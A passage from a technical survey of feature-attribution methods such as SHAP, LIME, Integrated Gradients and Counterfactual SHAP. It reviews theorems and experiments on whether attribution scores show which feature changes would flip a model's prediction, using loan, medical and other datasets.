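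Necessity fell with rank under SHAP, as before, but not under LIME, where changing the third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing the first or the second. In about 26% of cases that third feature was the Emergency Severity Index, the urgency level that a triage nurse assigns. Someone using LIME to choose which what-if question to ask first would have started with two less useful features.

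LIME and SHAP were also almost uncorrelated on this model, although they had agreed closely on Adult-Income and LendingClub. With this many features, which one ranks as most important may depend mainly on the method used.

Freezing any one of the top three features made no difference to DiCE's success. Whether the feature was free or frozen, DiCE found a change that flipped the prediction for essentially every patient when set to find one, and 68% of the counterfactuals when set to find eight. Because DiCE could change 221 other features instead, the result would be the same for nearly any ranking.

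### Comparing whole rankings

Pawar and colleagues ran the kind of test they recommend on three medical datasets. For each prediction, they ranked all the features by necessity, which they estimated from how often changing a feature alters the class of nearby samples. They then compared this ranking with SHAP's and LIME's using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, a correlation of $\tau$ means that two rankings agree on the order of a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of feature pairs.

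| Dataset | Features | SHAP and necessity | LIME and necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 7 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Heart disease | 13 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Cervical cancer | 24 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

These are averages over several ways of choosing the samples around the input. For heart disease, SHAP ranks about 72% of feature pairs in the same order as necessity does, and LIME ranks 64% in the same order, compared with 50% for guessing. The rankings clearly contain information about which features flip the prediction, but they also put many pairs in the wrong order.

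SHAP's correlation with necessity depended heavily on the comparison samples. On the heart data, it was 0.61 when SHAP used only samples that the model classified differently from the input, and 0.20 when it used only samples with the same classification. This makes sense because flipping a prediction means moving it to the other class, so comparing an applicant with people who already have the other outcome comes closer to answering what the applicant wants to know.

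The classifier in this study was linear, which should suit attributions. The agreement was probably imperfect partly because SHAP scores depend on how far the patient is from the average as well as on each feature's weight. A patient with average blood pressure gets a score of 0 for that feature, even if its weight is large and a moderate change in it would flip the prediction.

### Is there a better set of features than SHAP's top few?

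Someone who reads only the top of an attribution may be treating those features as a set that together accounts for the prediction. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, tested this. They define both terms with conditional probabilities. For a factor $c$, which is a condition that an input $z$ either meets or doesn't, and an outcome $y$,

$$PS(c,y) = P\bigl(f(z)=y \mid c(z)=1\bigr), \qquad PN(c,y) = P\bigl(c(z)=1 \mid f(z)=y\bigr).$$

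If the factor is "income below £30,000" and the outcome is refusal, the probability of sufficiency, $PS$, is the share of low-income applicants whom the model refuses. The probability of necessity, $PN$, is the share of refused applicants who have a low income. This $PN$ differs from the necessity that Mothilal and colleagues measure because it involves no change to anybody's income. A refused applicant therefore could not learn from a $PN$ of 90% whether a higher income would have helped.

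To measure the sufficiency of a set of features $S$, Watson and colleagues replace those features in other people's data with this applicant's values and calculate how often the model then gives this applicant's prediction. They show that for a yes-or-no prediction, this share is the quantity $v(S)$ from which SHAP computes its scores. A feature's SHAP score is therefore the average amount by which adding it to a set raises the set's sufficiency.

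A high average doesn't guarantee that the top few features work well together. Two features may both score highly even though either one makes the other redundant, like the warning signs $A_1$ and $A_2$ under $Y_1$. Watson and colleagues compared the joint sufficiency of SHAP's top $k$ features, for $k$ from 1 to 9, with that of the best set of the same size found by their own algorithm, LENS. They used 50 inputs from German credit data and 25 emails from a spam dataset. The LENS sets had higher sufficiency at every size they report.

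LENS examines all the possible sets and the comparison uses the one with the highest sufficiency, so SHAP could hardly have done better. The result still matters to readers who take the top three features as the best three-feature explanation of a prediction, because a better set often exists. It is weaker evidence about flips, because the set that secures the current prediction isn't necessarily the one to change. In *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025) likewise find that varying the balance between sufficiency and necessity can reveal important features that may otherwise go unnoticed.

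### Drilling prospects and self-explaining language models

Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on geophysical data in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*. Their models predict whether a drilling site will contain oil or gas, using 35 attributes and a database of more than 200 already drilled sites. They dropped the counterfactual generator, which they considered unreliable for sparse data with many features. To measure necessity, they varied one feature of a site and calculated the share of variations that flipped the prediction. To measure sufficiency, they copied a feature's value from one site into sites with the opposite prediction and calculated the share that switched. Because both measures are shares of cases, one rare flip doesn't count as a success, as it can in a search.

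In two of the four models, the second-ranked feature was more necessary than the first, under both LIME and SHAP. SHAP's ranking matched sufficiency well in all four, as one would expect if its scores are averages of gains in sufficiency.

The two failures are not independent, though, because one model was a naive Bayes classifier and the other was a vote among three models in which that classifier had five of the seven votes. The test is also less local than it looks, because Chowdhury and colleagues average each feature's necessity over the whole dataset, then use that average whenever the feature appears at a given rank. Their results show whether LIME and SHAP tend to put generally influential features first, but not whether changing the top feature for a particular site would flip the prediction for that site.

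Language models can also give their own rankings of which features influenced their decisions most. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to match clients with financial advisers and to name the three most influential of 18 facts about each client. They then replaced one fact at a time with the most different valid alternative and counted how often the recommendation changed. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, it changed in 62% of trials for the fact named first, 44% for the second and 32% for the third. Across all eight models, at least one unnamed fact mattered more by this measure than the weakest named one in 58% of responses, although that comparison is lopsided too, because it sets the strongest of 15 facts against the weakest of three.

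The size of the change also mattered. In a second task, the models rated how risky a prompt was and named the kinds of risky content that had most influenced the rating. When the researchers replaced a passage with another expression of the same risk, the rating changed about as often for the first kind named (31%) as for the second (33%) and third (31%). A more drastic substitution for the first kind changed the rating 71% of the time.

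## A proof that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than guessing

In tests on ordinary data, attributions carry some information about which changes flip a prediction, but how much depends on the model and the method. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, unless the reader knows the model is fairly simple, no way of reading the scores alone can guarantee better answers than guessing about what happens when a feature changes. Their theorem covers SHAP, Integrated Gradients and every other method with the same two common properties.

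### Two models with the same score

Suppose a bank's model has a single input, income, which is 2 for this applicant in some suitable unit, and the baseline is 0. The model might be either of these:

| | $f(z) = z$ | $f(z) = 3z - z^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output for the applicant, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Attribution score for income | 2 | 2 |
| Output if income rises to 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

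The score has to be 2 in both cases because of completeness, which makes a lone feature's score equal the output minus the baseline output. Yet a raise helps the applicant under one model and hurts them under the other, whose curve peaks at 1.5. In the curved example from Kumar and colleagues, the reader's mistake was to extrapolate in a straight line. Here, reading the attribution differently wouldn't help, because both models produce the same one. More features wouldn't help either. If both models also contain the same separate terms for debt and age, the scores for those features will match too.

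A score of 0 also doesn't guarantee that changing a feature will leave the output unchanged. The function $z^2 - 2z$ outputs 0 at both 0 and 2, so income scores 0, but raising it from 2 to 2.5 increases the output to 1.25. An auditor therefore can't rely on a score of 0 on its own to confirm that a model ignores a feature it shouldn't use. A feature can also have a positive score even though raising it further changes nothing, as with Sundararajan and colleagues' function that rises and then stays flat.

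### What "no better than guessing" means

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the what-if question as a hypothesis test. Let $H_1$ be the set of models for which the raise increases the output, and $H_0$ the set for which it decreases it. The reader knows the applicant's data, the baseline and the attribution $\phi(f)$, and knows that the bank's model belongs to some broad class, such as neural networks. A rule $h$ for reading attributions takes the scores and returns the probability of answering "it increases". Its sensitivity and specificity are

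$$\text{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f\in H_1} h(\phi(f)), \qquad \text{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f\in H_0} \bigl[1 - h(\phi(f))\bigr].$$

Sensitivity is the probability of a correct answer when the output would increase, and specificity is the same for a decrease. For a medical test, these would be averages over patients. Here they are the lowest values over all the models in each set, so they describe what the rule can guarantee. The theorem is that every rule satisfies

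$$\text{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \text{Sens}(h).$$

Someone who ignores the attribution and answers "it increases" with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1-p$, which meets the bound exactly. So no rule based on the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing. If a rule is right at least 90% of the time whenever a raise helps, then for some models where a raise hurts, it is right at most about 10% of the time.

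The bound follows from a pair like the one in the table. Both models have a score of 2, so $h$ returns the same value, $h(2)$, for both. Its sensitivity can't exceed $h(2)$, because $z$ is one of the models for which the output increases. Its specificity can't exceed $1 - h(2)$, because $3z - z^2$ is one of the models for which the output decreases. Sensitivity and specificity therefore add up to at most 1. The rest of the proof is to show that such pairs exist for other inputs, baselines and questions.

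### Where the pairs come from

Besides completeness, the proof requires linearity. This condition concerns additive models, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, and requires each feature to get the score it would get if its own term $f_j$ were the whole model. Together with completeness, it gives

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f_j(X_j)].$$

The score thus depends on the value of $f_j$ at the applicant's own income and on its average over the baseline. To build a pair, we can choose any shape for $f_j$ near the applicant's income, such as a rising one, and then raise or lower the function only farther away until the baseline average produces the score we want. We can then do the same with a falling shape, aiming for the same score.

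This recipe needs two assumptions. First, the baseline has to put some weight outside the neighbourhood that the question is about, because otherwise the adjustments would not affect the average. This assumption fails if the baseline in the table moves from 0 to 1.9. The scores then become 0.1 for $z$ and −0.09 for $3z - z^2$, so their signs alone distinguish the two models.

The other assumption is that the model class is rich enough to contain the adjusted functions. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Linear models don't, because they have the same slope near the applicant as everywhere else, so a reader who knows that the model is linear can recover the weight from the score. The theorem applies even if the bank's model isn't additive, as long as the reader can't rule out the additive models in the pair.

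### How often it happens

A guarantee can fail because of a few very unusual models, so the theorem doesn't show how often attributions mislead. That rate depends on which models one counts. For example, for the quadratics $az + bz^2$ with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0, the score is $2a + 4b$ and the slope at the input is $a + 4b$. If $a$ and $b$ are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on 0, the score and the slope have opposite signs for only about 7% of the quadratics. The rate for these quadratics doesn't show what happens with models that people train.

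Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on tabular and image datasets and computed attributions for test inputs. The first task was to infer from an attribution whether the output would rise or fall as a feature increased, and the second was to infer whether the output would respond much to the feature at all. They could find the correct answers by running the networks on altered inputs, which they also recommend to anyone with access to the model. Sensitivity and specificity in these experiments are ordinary frequencies rather than the worst cases the theorem covers, so the theorem did not determine the results in advance.

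SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing. On some of the tabular data, three other methods did better: LIME, the plain gradient (the model's slope at the input) and SmoothGrad, which averages the slope over many slightly altered copies of the input. On images, all the methods performed close to guessing.

The direction task put SHAP and Integrated Gradients at an unnecessary disadvantage by using the raw score. In a linear model, a score has the opposite sign to the feature's weight whenever the feature is below the baseline. With a baseline of 0, the score is $wx$, so if a feature is negative for half of the inputs, a reader who takes a positive score to mean "increasing this feature raises the output" will be wrong half of the time. Dividing the score by $x$ would give the right answer every time. Using each feature's minimum as the baseline would also avoid the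 problem in a linear model, because no input is below the minimum.

The theorem doesn't have this weakness, because it applies to every rule, including rules that use the applicant's income. The experiments are better evidence about people who go straight from the score to an answer, as four of the nine people Xuan and colleagues interviewed did, than about whether the scores of trained networks contain any usable information.

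### Why slopes did better on tables

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods all fit a simple model to the complicated one, but fit it to different altered inputs. The gradient and SmoothGrad use inputs a small random step away from the original. Integrated Gradients uses points on the line between the original and a baseline of zeros. SHAP, occlusion and the on-off version of LIME use copies of the original with some features set to zero.

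They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model in the class $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve when approximating $f$ over all inputs. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$. If $f$ and the explanations are linear, $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ is 0 and the bound is trivial. If $f$ is strongly curved, an explanation that is good for one set of changes must be bad for some other set.

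Han and colleagues tested this on World Health Organization data, predicting a country's life expectancy from 20 features. When the model was a linear regression, the gradient and SmoothGrad returned its weights, while SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients returned each weight multiplied by the input. The sign of this product can mislead in the direction task.

Next they used a neural network with three hidden layers. They changed the features that each method ranked lowest for a prediction and measured how far the output moved. If a method had correctly identified unimportant features, the output should barely move. When they set the features to zero, SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients did best, but when they added a little random noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A method's success therefore depended on the kind of change. An applicant who asks about a modest raise is asking about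 a small change, not an income of zero, and Bilodeau and colleagues' tasks also concern behaviour near the input.

The slope does separate the two models in the table, since at an income of 2 it is 1 for $z$ and −1 for $3z - z^2$. By itself, though, it describes only an arbitrarily small step. To say anything about a raise of 0.5, the reader also needs to know how fast the slope can change. If it changes by at most $\beta$ per unit, then

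$$\bigl|f(x+h) - f(x) - h f'(x)\bigr| \le \tfrac12 \beta h^2.$$

For $3z - z^2$, $\beta$ is 2, so raising the input from 2 to 2.5 must lower the output by between 0.25 and 0.75. The actual drop is 0.75. With no limit on $\beta$, the output at 2.5 could be anything. This may partly explain why slopes did no better than the other methods on images, if those networks' slopes change quickly from one input to the next.

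### The worst case and the models people train

A natural objection to the theorem is that it shows only that a misleading pair exists somewhere in a large class of functions, while the model a bank trains on real data may be nothing like the troublesome member of that pair. The tests on credit and medical data give this objection some support, since higher-ranked features were generally more likely to flip the prediction. However, Pawar and colleagues' classifier was linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to a reader who knew that.

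The functions in the proof can be simple. For example, $3z - z^2$ rises and then falls, and a medical model's output could easily change direction once too, if the model treats both low and high blood pressure as dangerous. Létoffé and colleagues report misleading SHAP scores even in smooth models that can be differentiated any number of times.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extend the argument to decision trees, which are common on tabular data, and to methods that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover. They start with all the models in a class that give the applicant's prediction, then keep only those that would also produce the applicant's explanation. For a random set of other people, the remaining models may still be able to produce every pattern of outputs that the original models could. If so, the reader has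 learned nothing from the explanation about the model's outputs for those people. The explanation is uninformative if this holds with probability 1 for random sets of every size.

By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can assign any outputs to any finite group of other people without changing the applicant's SHAP values, by putting each person in a separate tiny region that avoids those inputs.

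SHAP is uninformative even for additive models whose terms are trees of unlimited depth, although each SHAP value in an additive model is exactly the feature's own term minus that term's average. You can't infer the income term's value at £31,000 from its value at £30,000 if the tree can jump anywhere in between. Adding attributions for any finite number of other people doesn't help.

If the reader knows that the tree's depth is at most $K$, SHAP becomes informative. Such a tree has at most $2^K$ different outputs (eight for a depth of 3), which makes it harder to match both the attribution and arbitrary outputs elsewhere. "Informative" here means only that the attribution rules out some pattern of outputs, which may not be enough to answer the applicant's question.

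These results are also worst-case, since they concern what a reader can exclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open what a reader could conclude with high probability, and they accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for debugging or exploring data. Under their definition, a correct answer at a single point does not make an explanation informative, because a random sample almost never contains that exact point. An ordinary counterfactual explanation of a complex model therefore counts as uninformative, even though telling an applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough answers one what-if question.

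The objection is strongest for nearly linear models. Suppose the output always stays within $\varepsilon$ of some linear function, and SHAP averages unknown features over the whole baseline population. Every difference $v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)$ is then within $2\varepsilon$ of $w_i(x_i - m_i)$, and so is the SHAP value. The applicant in the earlier example has an income of 40, compared with a mean of 50, and a SHAP value of −5. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the weight on income is between 0.48 and 0.52, and 4 more units of income will add 2 points to the output, give or take 0.28.

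For the same nearly linear models, Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is uninformative, because a tiny wiggle in the model at the applicant's position can give the gradient any value. So a SHAP score can be the better guide when a model is nearly linear overall but rough up close, while the gradient is better when the model is smooth but curved. The reader has to know which case applies, and neither attribution shows this. Sarpong and Commey recommend publishing attributions with the baseline and other assumptions behind them. For what-if questions, a bank would also have to publish something about how complicated its model is.

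### When the best direction changes

Some applicants only want to know which way to change their features. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that for some continuous models no attribution method, complete or not, can be both "recourse sensitive" and robust. They treat the scores as a direction in which to change the features. The user can move a distance of at most $\delta$ and wants an improvement of at least $\tau$. A method is recourse sensitive if, whenever such an improvement is within reach, the direction leads towards a reachable point that provides it. A method is robust if the direction changes continuously with the input, so that nearly identical applicants get nearly identical advice.

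The function $f(x) = x^2$, with a single feature, illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose a user can change $x$ by 2 and wants to raise the output by 1. A user below −0.75 has to move left, a user above 0.75 has to move right, and a user in between can move either way. For its sign to show the right direction, the attribution must be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If it also changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between. At that point it doesn't indicate a direction, even though moving either way would work.

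Integrated Gradients varies continuously in examples of this sort, so it must fail on recourse in some of them. Fokkema and colleagues use $f(x) = e^{-x^2}$ with a baseline of 0 and a user who wants to lower the output. The score is $f(x) - 1$, which is negative everywhere except at 0, so following it means moving left. A user at 2 who can move by 1 would end up at 1, where the output is about twenty times higher, although moving right to 3 would have lowered it.

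They also tested a model that checks profile pictures and accepts one if the person's average brightness differs enough from the background's. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all produced a uniform map, even though darkening the background would have been enough to get the picture accepted. The model squares the difference in brightness, so a picture with no difference is at the bottom of a curve like $x^2$.

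This theorem assumes that attributions show which way to change the input, which the designers of SHAP and Integrated Gradients didn't promise. It also assumes that attributions should vary continuously with the input. Fokkema and colleagues would give up that requirement first, since a user who needs recourse gains little from stable but useless advice. Counterfactual explanations that find the nearest successful change always provide recourse when it is within reach, though they occasionally change abruptly between similar inputs. Fokkema and colleagues also suggest listing several directions instead of one.

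An attribution method can have both properties if the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning that any mixture of two accepted applicants is also accepted. The nearest accepted point is then unique and shifts gradually with the input. Linear classifiers satisfy this condition, but few complicated models do.

### Dropping completeness or linearity

A method can avoid Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem by giving up one of its two conditions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls completeness "overly restrictive" and keeps only linearity. It first defines explanations for indicator functions, which are 1 inside a region and 0 outside, then adds them up to explain the full model. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduces a method with neither property, for tracing a language model's outputs to its internal representations and weights. The method only compares scores with one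 another, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing, and their total has no meaning.

A method can escape the theorem and still answer what-if questions poorly, as the gradient's results on images show. Other limits also still apply. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a proof, checked by computer in the Lean language, that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated, because equally good models can rely on different features from a correlated group. Averaging the attributions of many models makes the ranking more stable, but the average no longer describes the particular model that refused the applicant.

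## Counterfactual SHAP: an attribution designed to show what to change

Most of the failures so far involve attributions that compare the applicant with the whole population. A refused applicant usually has in mind a comparison with similar people who got the loan. Albini, Long and colleagues (2022) build a method on that comparison in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*. They argue that SHAP gives poor guidance on what to change because its baseline is arbitrary and its scores don't show which way to change each feature, and that both problems can be fixed.

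In one of the paper's illustrations, a refused applicant has two features, A and B. When the baseline is the training data, SHAP gives A a negative score, meaning that A counted against refusal, because the applicant's A is better than most people's. That is correct, but it could lead the applicant to leave A alone. When the baseline is accepted people close to the applicant, both features count towards refusal, and A counts more because the model's output near the applicant is more sensitive to A than to B.

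### From a refused applicant to scores and directions

In their set-up, the model's output $f(x)$ measures risk and the lender refuses anyone above a threshold $t$. A positive score therefore means that a feature pushed towards refusal. The method, Counterfactual SHAP, has three steps:

1. Find the 100 people in the training data who are most similar to the applicant among those whom the model accepts. To put features on a common scale, the method converts each value to its quantile, so an income above 30% of the training data becomes 0.3. The distance between two people is the sum of the differences in their quantiles.
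2. Compute ordinary SHAP values with these 100 people as the baseline. An unknown feature takes its values from them, and not from the population.
3. For each feature, compare the applicant's value $x_i$ with the average $\bar{x}'_i$ among the 100. The direction is $\tau_i = \text{sgn}(\bar{x}'_i - x_i)$, which is +1 for "raise it" and −1 for "lower it".

The explanation consists of the scores and the directions. Any program that generates several counterfactuals could replace the first step. Albini and colleagues chose neighbours because they are real people from the data, whereas many generators produce implausible counterfactuals.

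The scores are still complete, meaning they add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output for the 100 neighbours. If those neighbours were all exactly at the threshold $t$, the total would be the applicant's distance from it, which an ordinary attribution leaves out. In the version that Albini and colleagues mainly tested, the neighbours were well past the threshold. Their average output differed from $t$ by 0.52, 0.27 and 0.66 on the three datasets, compared with 0.44, 0.10 and 0.46 for the training data as a whole. Moving each neighbour towards the applicant until it reached the boundary reduced the difference to between 0.07 and 0.08 and hardly affected the other results. A lender that wanted the scores to show the distance would need this variant, though it could also state the distance separately.

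### Measuring the cost of following the advice

An attribution doesn't specify what anyone should do with it, so Albini and colleagues set out the assumptions under which it becomes advice:

- The applicant moves each feature in the direction given.
- The applicant changes only features with positive scores, which are the ones that counted towards refusal.
- The applicant changes only the $k$ features with the highest scores. US credit rules require lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal, so a short list is realistic.
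- The cost of a change is the number of quantiles moved.

They then consider two ways to divide the effort among the $k$ features. It can be proportional to the scores, or random, which allows for applicants who find some features harder to change and for lenders who disclose only the names of the top features. Either way, the applicant moves along a straight line in quantile space:

$$Q_i(x') - Q_i(x) = \lambda\, w_i\, \tau_i \quad \text{for the top } k \text{ features},$$

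where $Q_i$ converts feature $i$ to its quantile, $w_i$ is the score or a random number between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is the total effort. Features outside the top $k$ stay fixed. The "counterfactual-ability" of an explanation is minus the cost of the cheapest point on this line where the decision flips. If an applicant has to move from the 30th to the 45th percentile of income and from the 70th to the 60th percentile of debt, the cost is 0.15 + 0.10 and the counterfactual-ability is −0.25. If the line never reaches an acceptance, it is minus infinity.

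The tests involved no people, and Albini and colleagues say they don't claim to have solved the problem of predicting how users would act. The measure shows how good the advice would be for someone who followed it in this particular way.

### Results on two loan datasets and one of wines

They trained boosted trees on HELOC (applications for home equity lines of credit, 23 features), Lending Club (20 features) and Wine Quality (11 features). For up to 4,000 inputs with the unwanted prediction, they compared Counterfactual SHAP with SHAP using three other baselines: the training data, the training examples with the other true label, and the training examples with the other predicted class. The last was the hardest to beat. The table gives the percentage of inputs for which Counterfactual SHAP flipped the prediction with a smaller change than SHAP with that baseline, minus the percentage for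 which it needed a larger one.

| Features changed | HELOC | Lending Club | Wine Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −7.8 | +7.9 |
| 2 | +3.7 | +1.6 | +15.3 |
| 3 | +6.3 | +5.0 | +15.2 |
| 4 | +5.1 | +9.8 | +12.0 |
| 5 | +6.4 | +17.1 | +9.7 |

Most of these improvements are modest. Without ties, +6.4 means winning about 53% of the time and losing 47%. The figures also don't show how much less the input had to change to flip the prediction.

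Albini and colleagues conclude that their method beats the alternatives on all three datasets, but in this table it does so only for applicants who change at least two features. For applicants who change only one, the rival baseline was better on both loan datasets at every number of neighbours they tried, from 1 to 1,000. The number of neighbours also had a large effect on other results. With a single neighbour and five features to change, the HELOC result fell to −31.7. With 1,000 neighbours, the wine result fell to −37.0. The wine data has only 3,428 training examples, so the 1,000 neighbours were no longer very near.

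The comparison also varies both the baseline and the directions in which features are changed. Counterfactual SHAP gives each applicant individual directions. The three other methods don't provide directions, so Albini and colleagues gave each feature a single direction for all applicants, based on its correlation with the true labels. An applicant whose best move goes against the general trend would do badly under any of these three methods, even if its scores picked the right feature. Some of Counterfactual SHAP's advantage may therefore come from its directions rather than its new baseline.

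Counterfactual SHAP also led to more plausible flips on all three datasets, as measured by how close the changed input was to real examples. It took about as long to compute as SHAP with a baseline of the same size.

### When the scores are just counts

A simpler way to get importance scores from counterfactuals is to generate several and count how often each feature changes. Mothilal and colleagues proposed this in the paper where they measured necessity and sufficiency. Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* that under certain conditions these counts equal Shapley values.

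Three adjustments make them equal. The Shapley calculation has to use the decision, counted as 0 or 1, instead of the model's output. The count has to divide one point equally among the changed features, so that each of $c$ features gets $1/c$. And every counterfactual has to be "maximally sparse", which means that restoring the original values of any one or more of the changed features brings back the refusal.

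The proof starts from one such counterfactual and restores the applicant's own values one at a time, in random order. Restoring a feature that is the same in both changes nothing, so that feature scores 0. Restoring the first of the $c$ changed features turns the acceptance into a refusal, and restoring the rest has no further effect. Each changed feature is equally likely to be first, so each scores $1/c$, which is also its share of the count. Averaging over several counterfactuals preserves the equality.

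Without sparsity, the two can differ a lot. In one example from the paper, the model refuses an applicant if

$$x_1 \text{ and } \bigl(x_2 \text{ or } (x_3 \text{ and } x_4)\bigr).$$

All six features are 1 for this applicant, and the counterfactual sets the first five to 0. The count gives each of the five 1/5, including $x_5$, which the model ignores. The Shapley values are 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 0. Giving $x_5$ zero is an advantage, since nearby accepted people usually differ from the applicant in ways that have nothing to do with the decision.

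The high score for $x_1$ is harder to interpret. Because $x_1$ is necessary for the refusal, changing it alone gets the loan. Albini and colleagues instead describe it as necessary for the counterfactual, in the sense that restoring it alone would undo the acceptance. Restoring it alone would not do so, because a refusal also requires $x_2$, or both $x_3$ and $x_4$. Swapping every "and" in the rule with "or", and vice versa, leaves the Shapley values unchanged if the counterfactual stays the baseline, since a Shapley value averages over all orders and the swap amounts to reversing them. Under the swapped rule, however, changing $x_1$ alone does not get the loan.

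The 2023 paper also reports experiments on the HELOC, Lending Club and Adult census datasets. Requiring sparse counterfactuals changed the feature rankings considerably. Kendall's correlation between the rankings with and without this requirement was between 0.43 and 0.84 for SHAP-based methods and between 0.03 and 0.77 for counts. Using the model's decision instead of its output made much less difference, with correlations of 0.89 or higher.

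Yet the SHAP-based methods did not differ much in necessity, sufficiency or counterfactual-ability. The largest difference was in plausibility on Lending Club. A correlation of 0.43 means that two rankings disagree on more than a quarter of feature pairs. So either many different rankings are about equally useful for finding a change that flips the prediction, or these measures are too coarse to separate them. Either way, once the baseline consists of counterfactuals, refining the Shapley calculation further seems to add little. The counts varied much more, which is consistent with their failure to separate features that matter from features that merely differ.

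### Is one change enough?

The three scoring rules of Fernández-Loría and colleagues are a good test of counterfactual SHAP. The applicant's file is $(1,1,1)$, and ordinary Shapley values for the decision were 0.5, 0.5 and 0 under every rule. The values in the table use only the nearest accepted files as the baseline.

| Rule | Nearest accepted files | Counterfactual SHAP scores for the decision | How often each feature changes | What gets the loan |
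|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Y_1$ | (0,0,1) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | $A_1$ and $A_2$ together |
| $Y_2$ | (0,1,1) and (1,0,1) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | $A_1$ or $A_2$ alone |
| $Y_3$ | (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,0) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Any one alone |

The new baseline is much better at showing which features to change first. It corrects the false zero for $A_3$ under $Y_3$. It also works on the raw score of $Y_1$, where ordinary SHAP ranked the useless $A_3$ first with a value of 10. With $(0,0,1)$ as the baseline, $A_3$ scores 0 and the other two features score 11 each.

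It still doesn't separate $Y_1$ from $Y_2$. Both get the same scores and directions, which are to lower $A_1$ and $A_2$ and leave $A_3$ alone. After its first step, the algorithm had enough information to tell them apart, but averaging then discarded it. Each accepted file for $Y_2$ differs from the applicant's in one place, while the accepted file for $Y_1$ differs in two.

The plain counts keep this information because they add up to the average number of features changed, which is 2 under $Y_1$ and 1 under $Y_2$. Dividing each point among the changed features makes the counts complete, like Shapley values, but removes this difference. Plain counts only work with sparse counterfactuals, though. Real neighbours tend to differ from the applicant in many features, so plain counts based on them would suggest changing nearly everything.

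Counterfactual-ability doesn't test for this problem either. The researchers find the smallest change that flips the decision by running the model at points along the line. The applicant gets the direction of the line but not the point where the decision flips.

### Does the impossibility proof cover a baseline that moves?

As stated, the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to Counterfactual SHAP. They fix the baseline before constructing two models with the same attribution, but Counterfactual SHAP chooses its baseline after seeing the model, so the two models can end up with different baselines. The theorem also requires linearity, and Albini and colleagues point out that Counterfactual SHAP as a whole typically isn't linear, because the people a full model accepts may not be the people one of its parts would accept.

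The method even distinguishes the two models used earlier to explain the theorem, $z$ and $3z - z^2$, with the applicant's income at 2. Suppose the bank lends when the output is at least 2.2 and the data include people at every income. The first model accepts incomes of 2.2 or more, and the second accepts only those between about 1.28 and 1.72. The applicant is 0.2 short of the threshold under both models, so income gets a score of the same size. But the nearest accepted people have higher incomes than the applicant under the first model and lower incomes under the second, so the method correctly gives opposite directions of change.

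A similar argument still works for other questions, however. Counterfactual SHAP runs the model only on the training data and on inputs that combine the applicant's features with those of people in the data. Suppose the applicant's income is 30 and nobody in the data has an income between 30 and 40. One model lends at incomes of 33 and above, another at 39 and above, and they agree on every input the method uses. The method therefore gives the same neighbours, scores and directions for both. If the applicant asks whether 35 would be enough, any rule for answering from the explanation gives the same response for both models, so its sensitivity and specificity again add up to at most 1. Both are ordinary models that favour higher incomes.

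Fokkema and colleagues proved that recourse and robustness can conflict for any method that assigns each input a direction, however it chooses its baseline, so their proof covers Counterfactual SHAP. Suppose a model accepts values below −1 or above 1, and an applicant at 0 has equally many accepted neighbours at matching distances on each side. The neighbours' values average 0, so Counterfactual SHAP gives no direction.

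## Students predicting an income model and a film-review model

Hase and Bansal asked people to predict a model's outputs, first without explanations and then with them, whereas Albini and colleagues assumed how a person would follow their method's advice. Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, because the explanations used probabilities and weights. They excluded three and tested ten of the others a second time with a different dataset and method, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 predictions.

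The students predicted the outputs of neural networks on two tasks. In one, the model decides from census data (the Adult dataset) whether a person earns more than $50,000. In the other, it decides whether an excerpt from a film review is positive or negative. In each test, a student saw one of five kinds of explanation:

- **LIME** lists five features with their weights, a starting value, and the total.
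- **Anchor** gives a rule, such as "the review contains this word", that makes the same prediction very likely whenever it holds.
- **Decision Boundary** shows a series of edits leading to a similar input with the opposite prediction.
- **Prototype** shows the most similar known case and up to six feature scores.
- **Composite** combines the other four.

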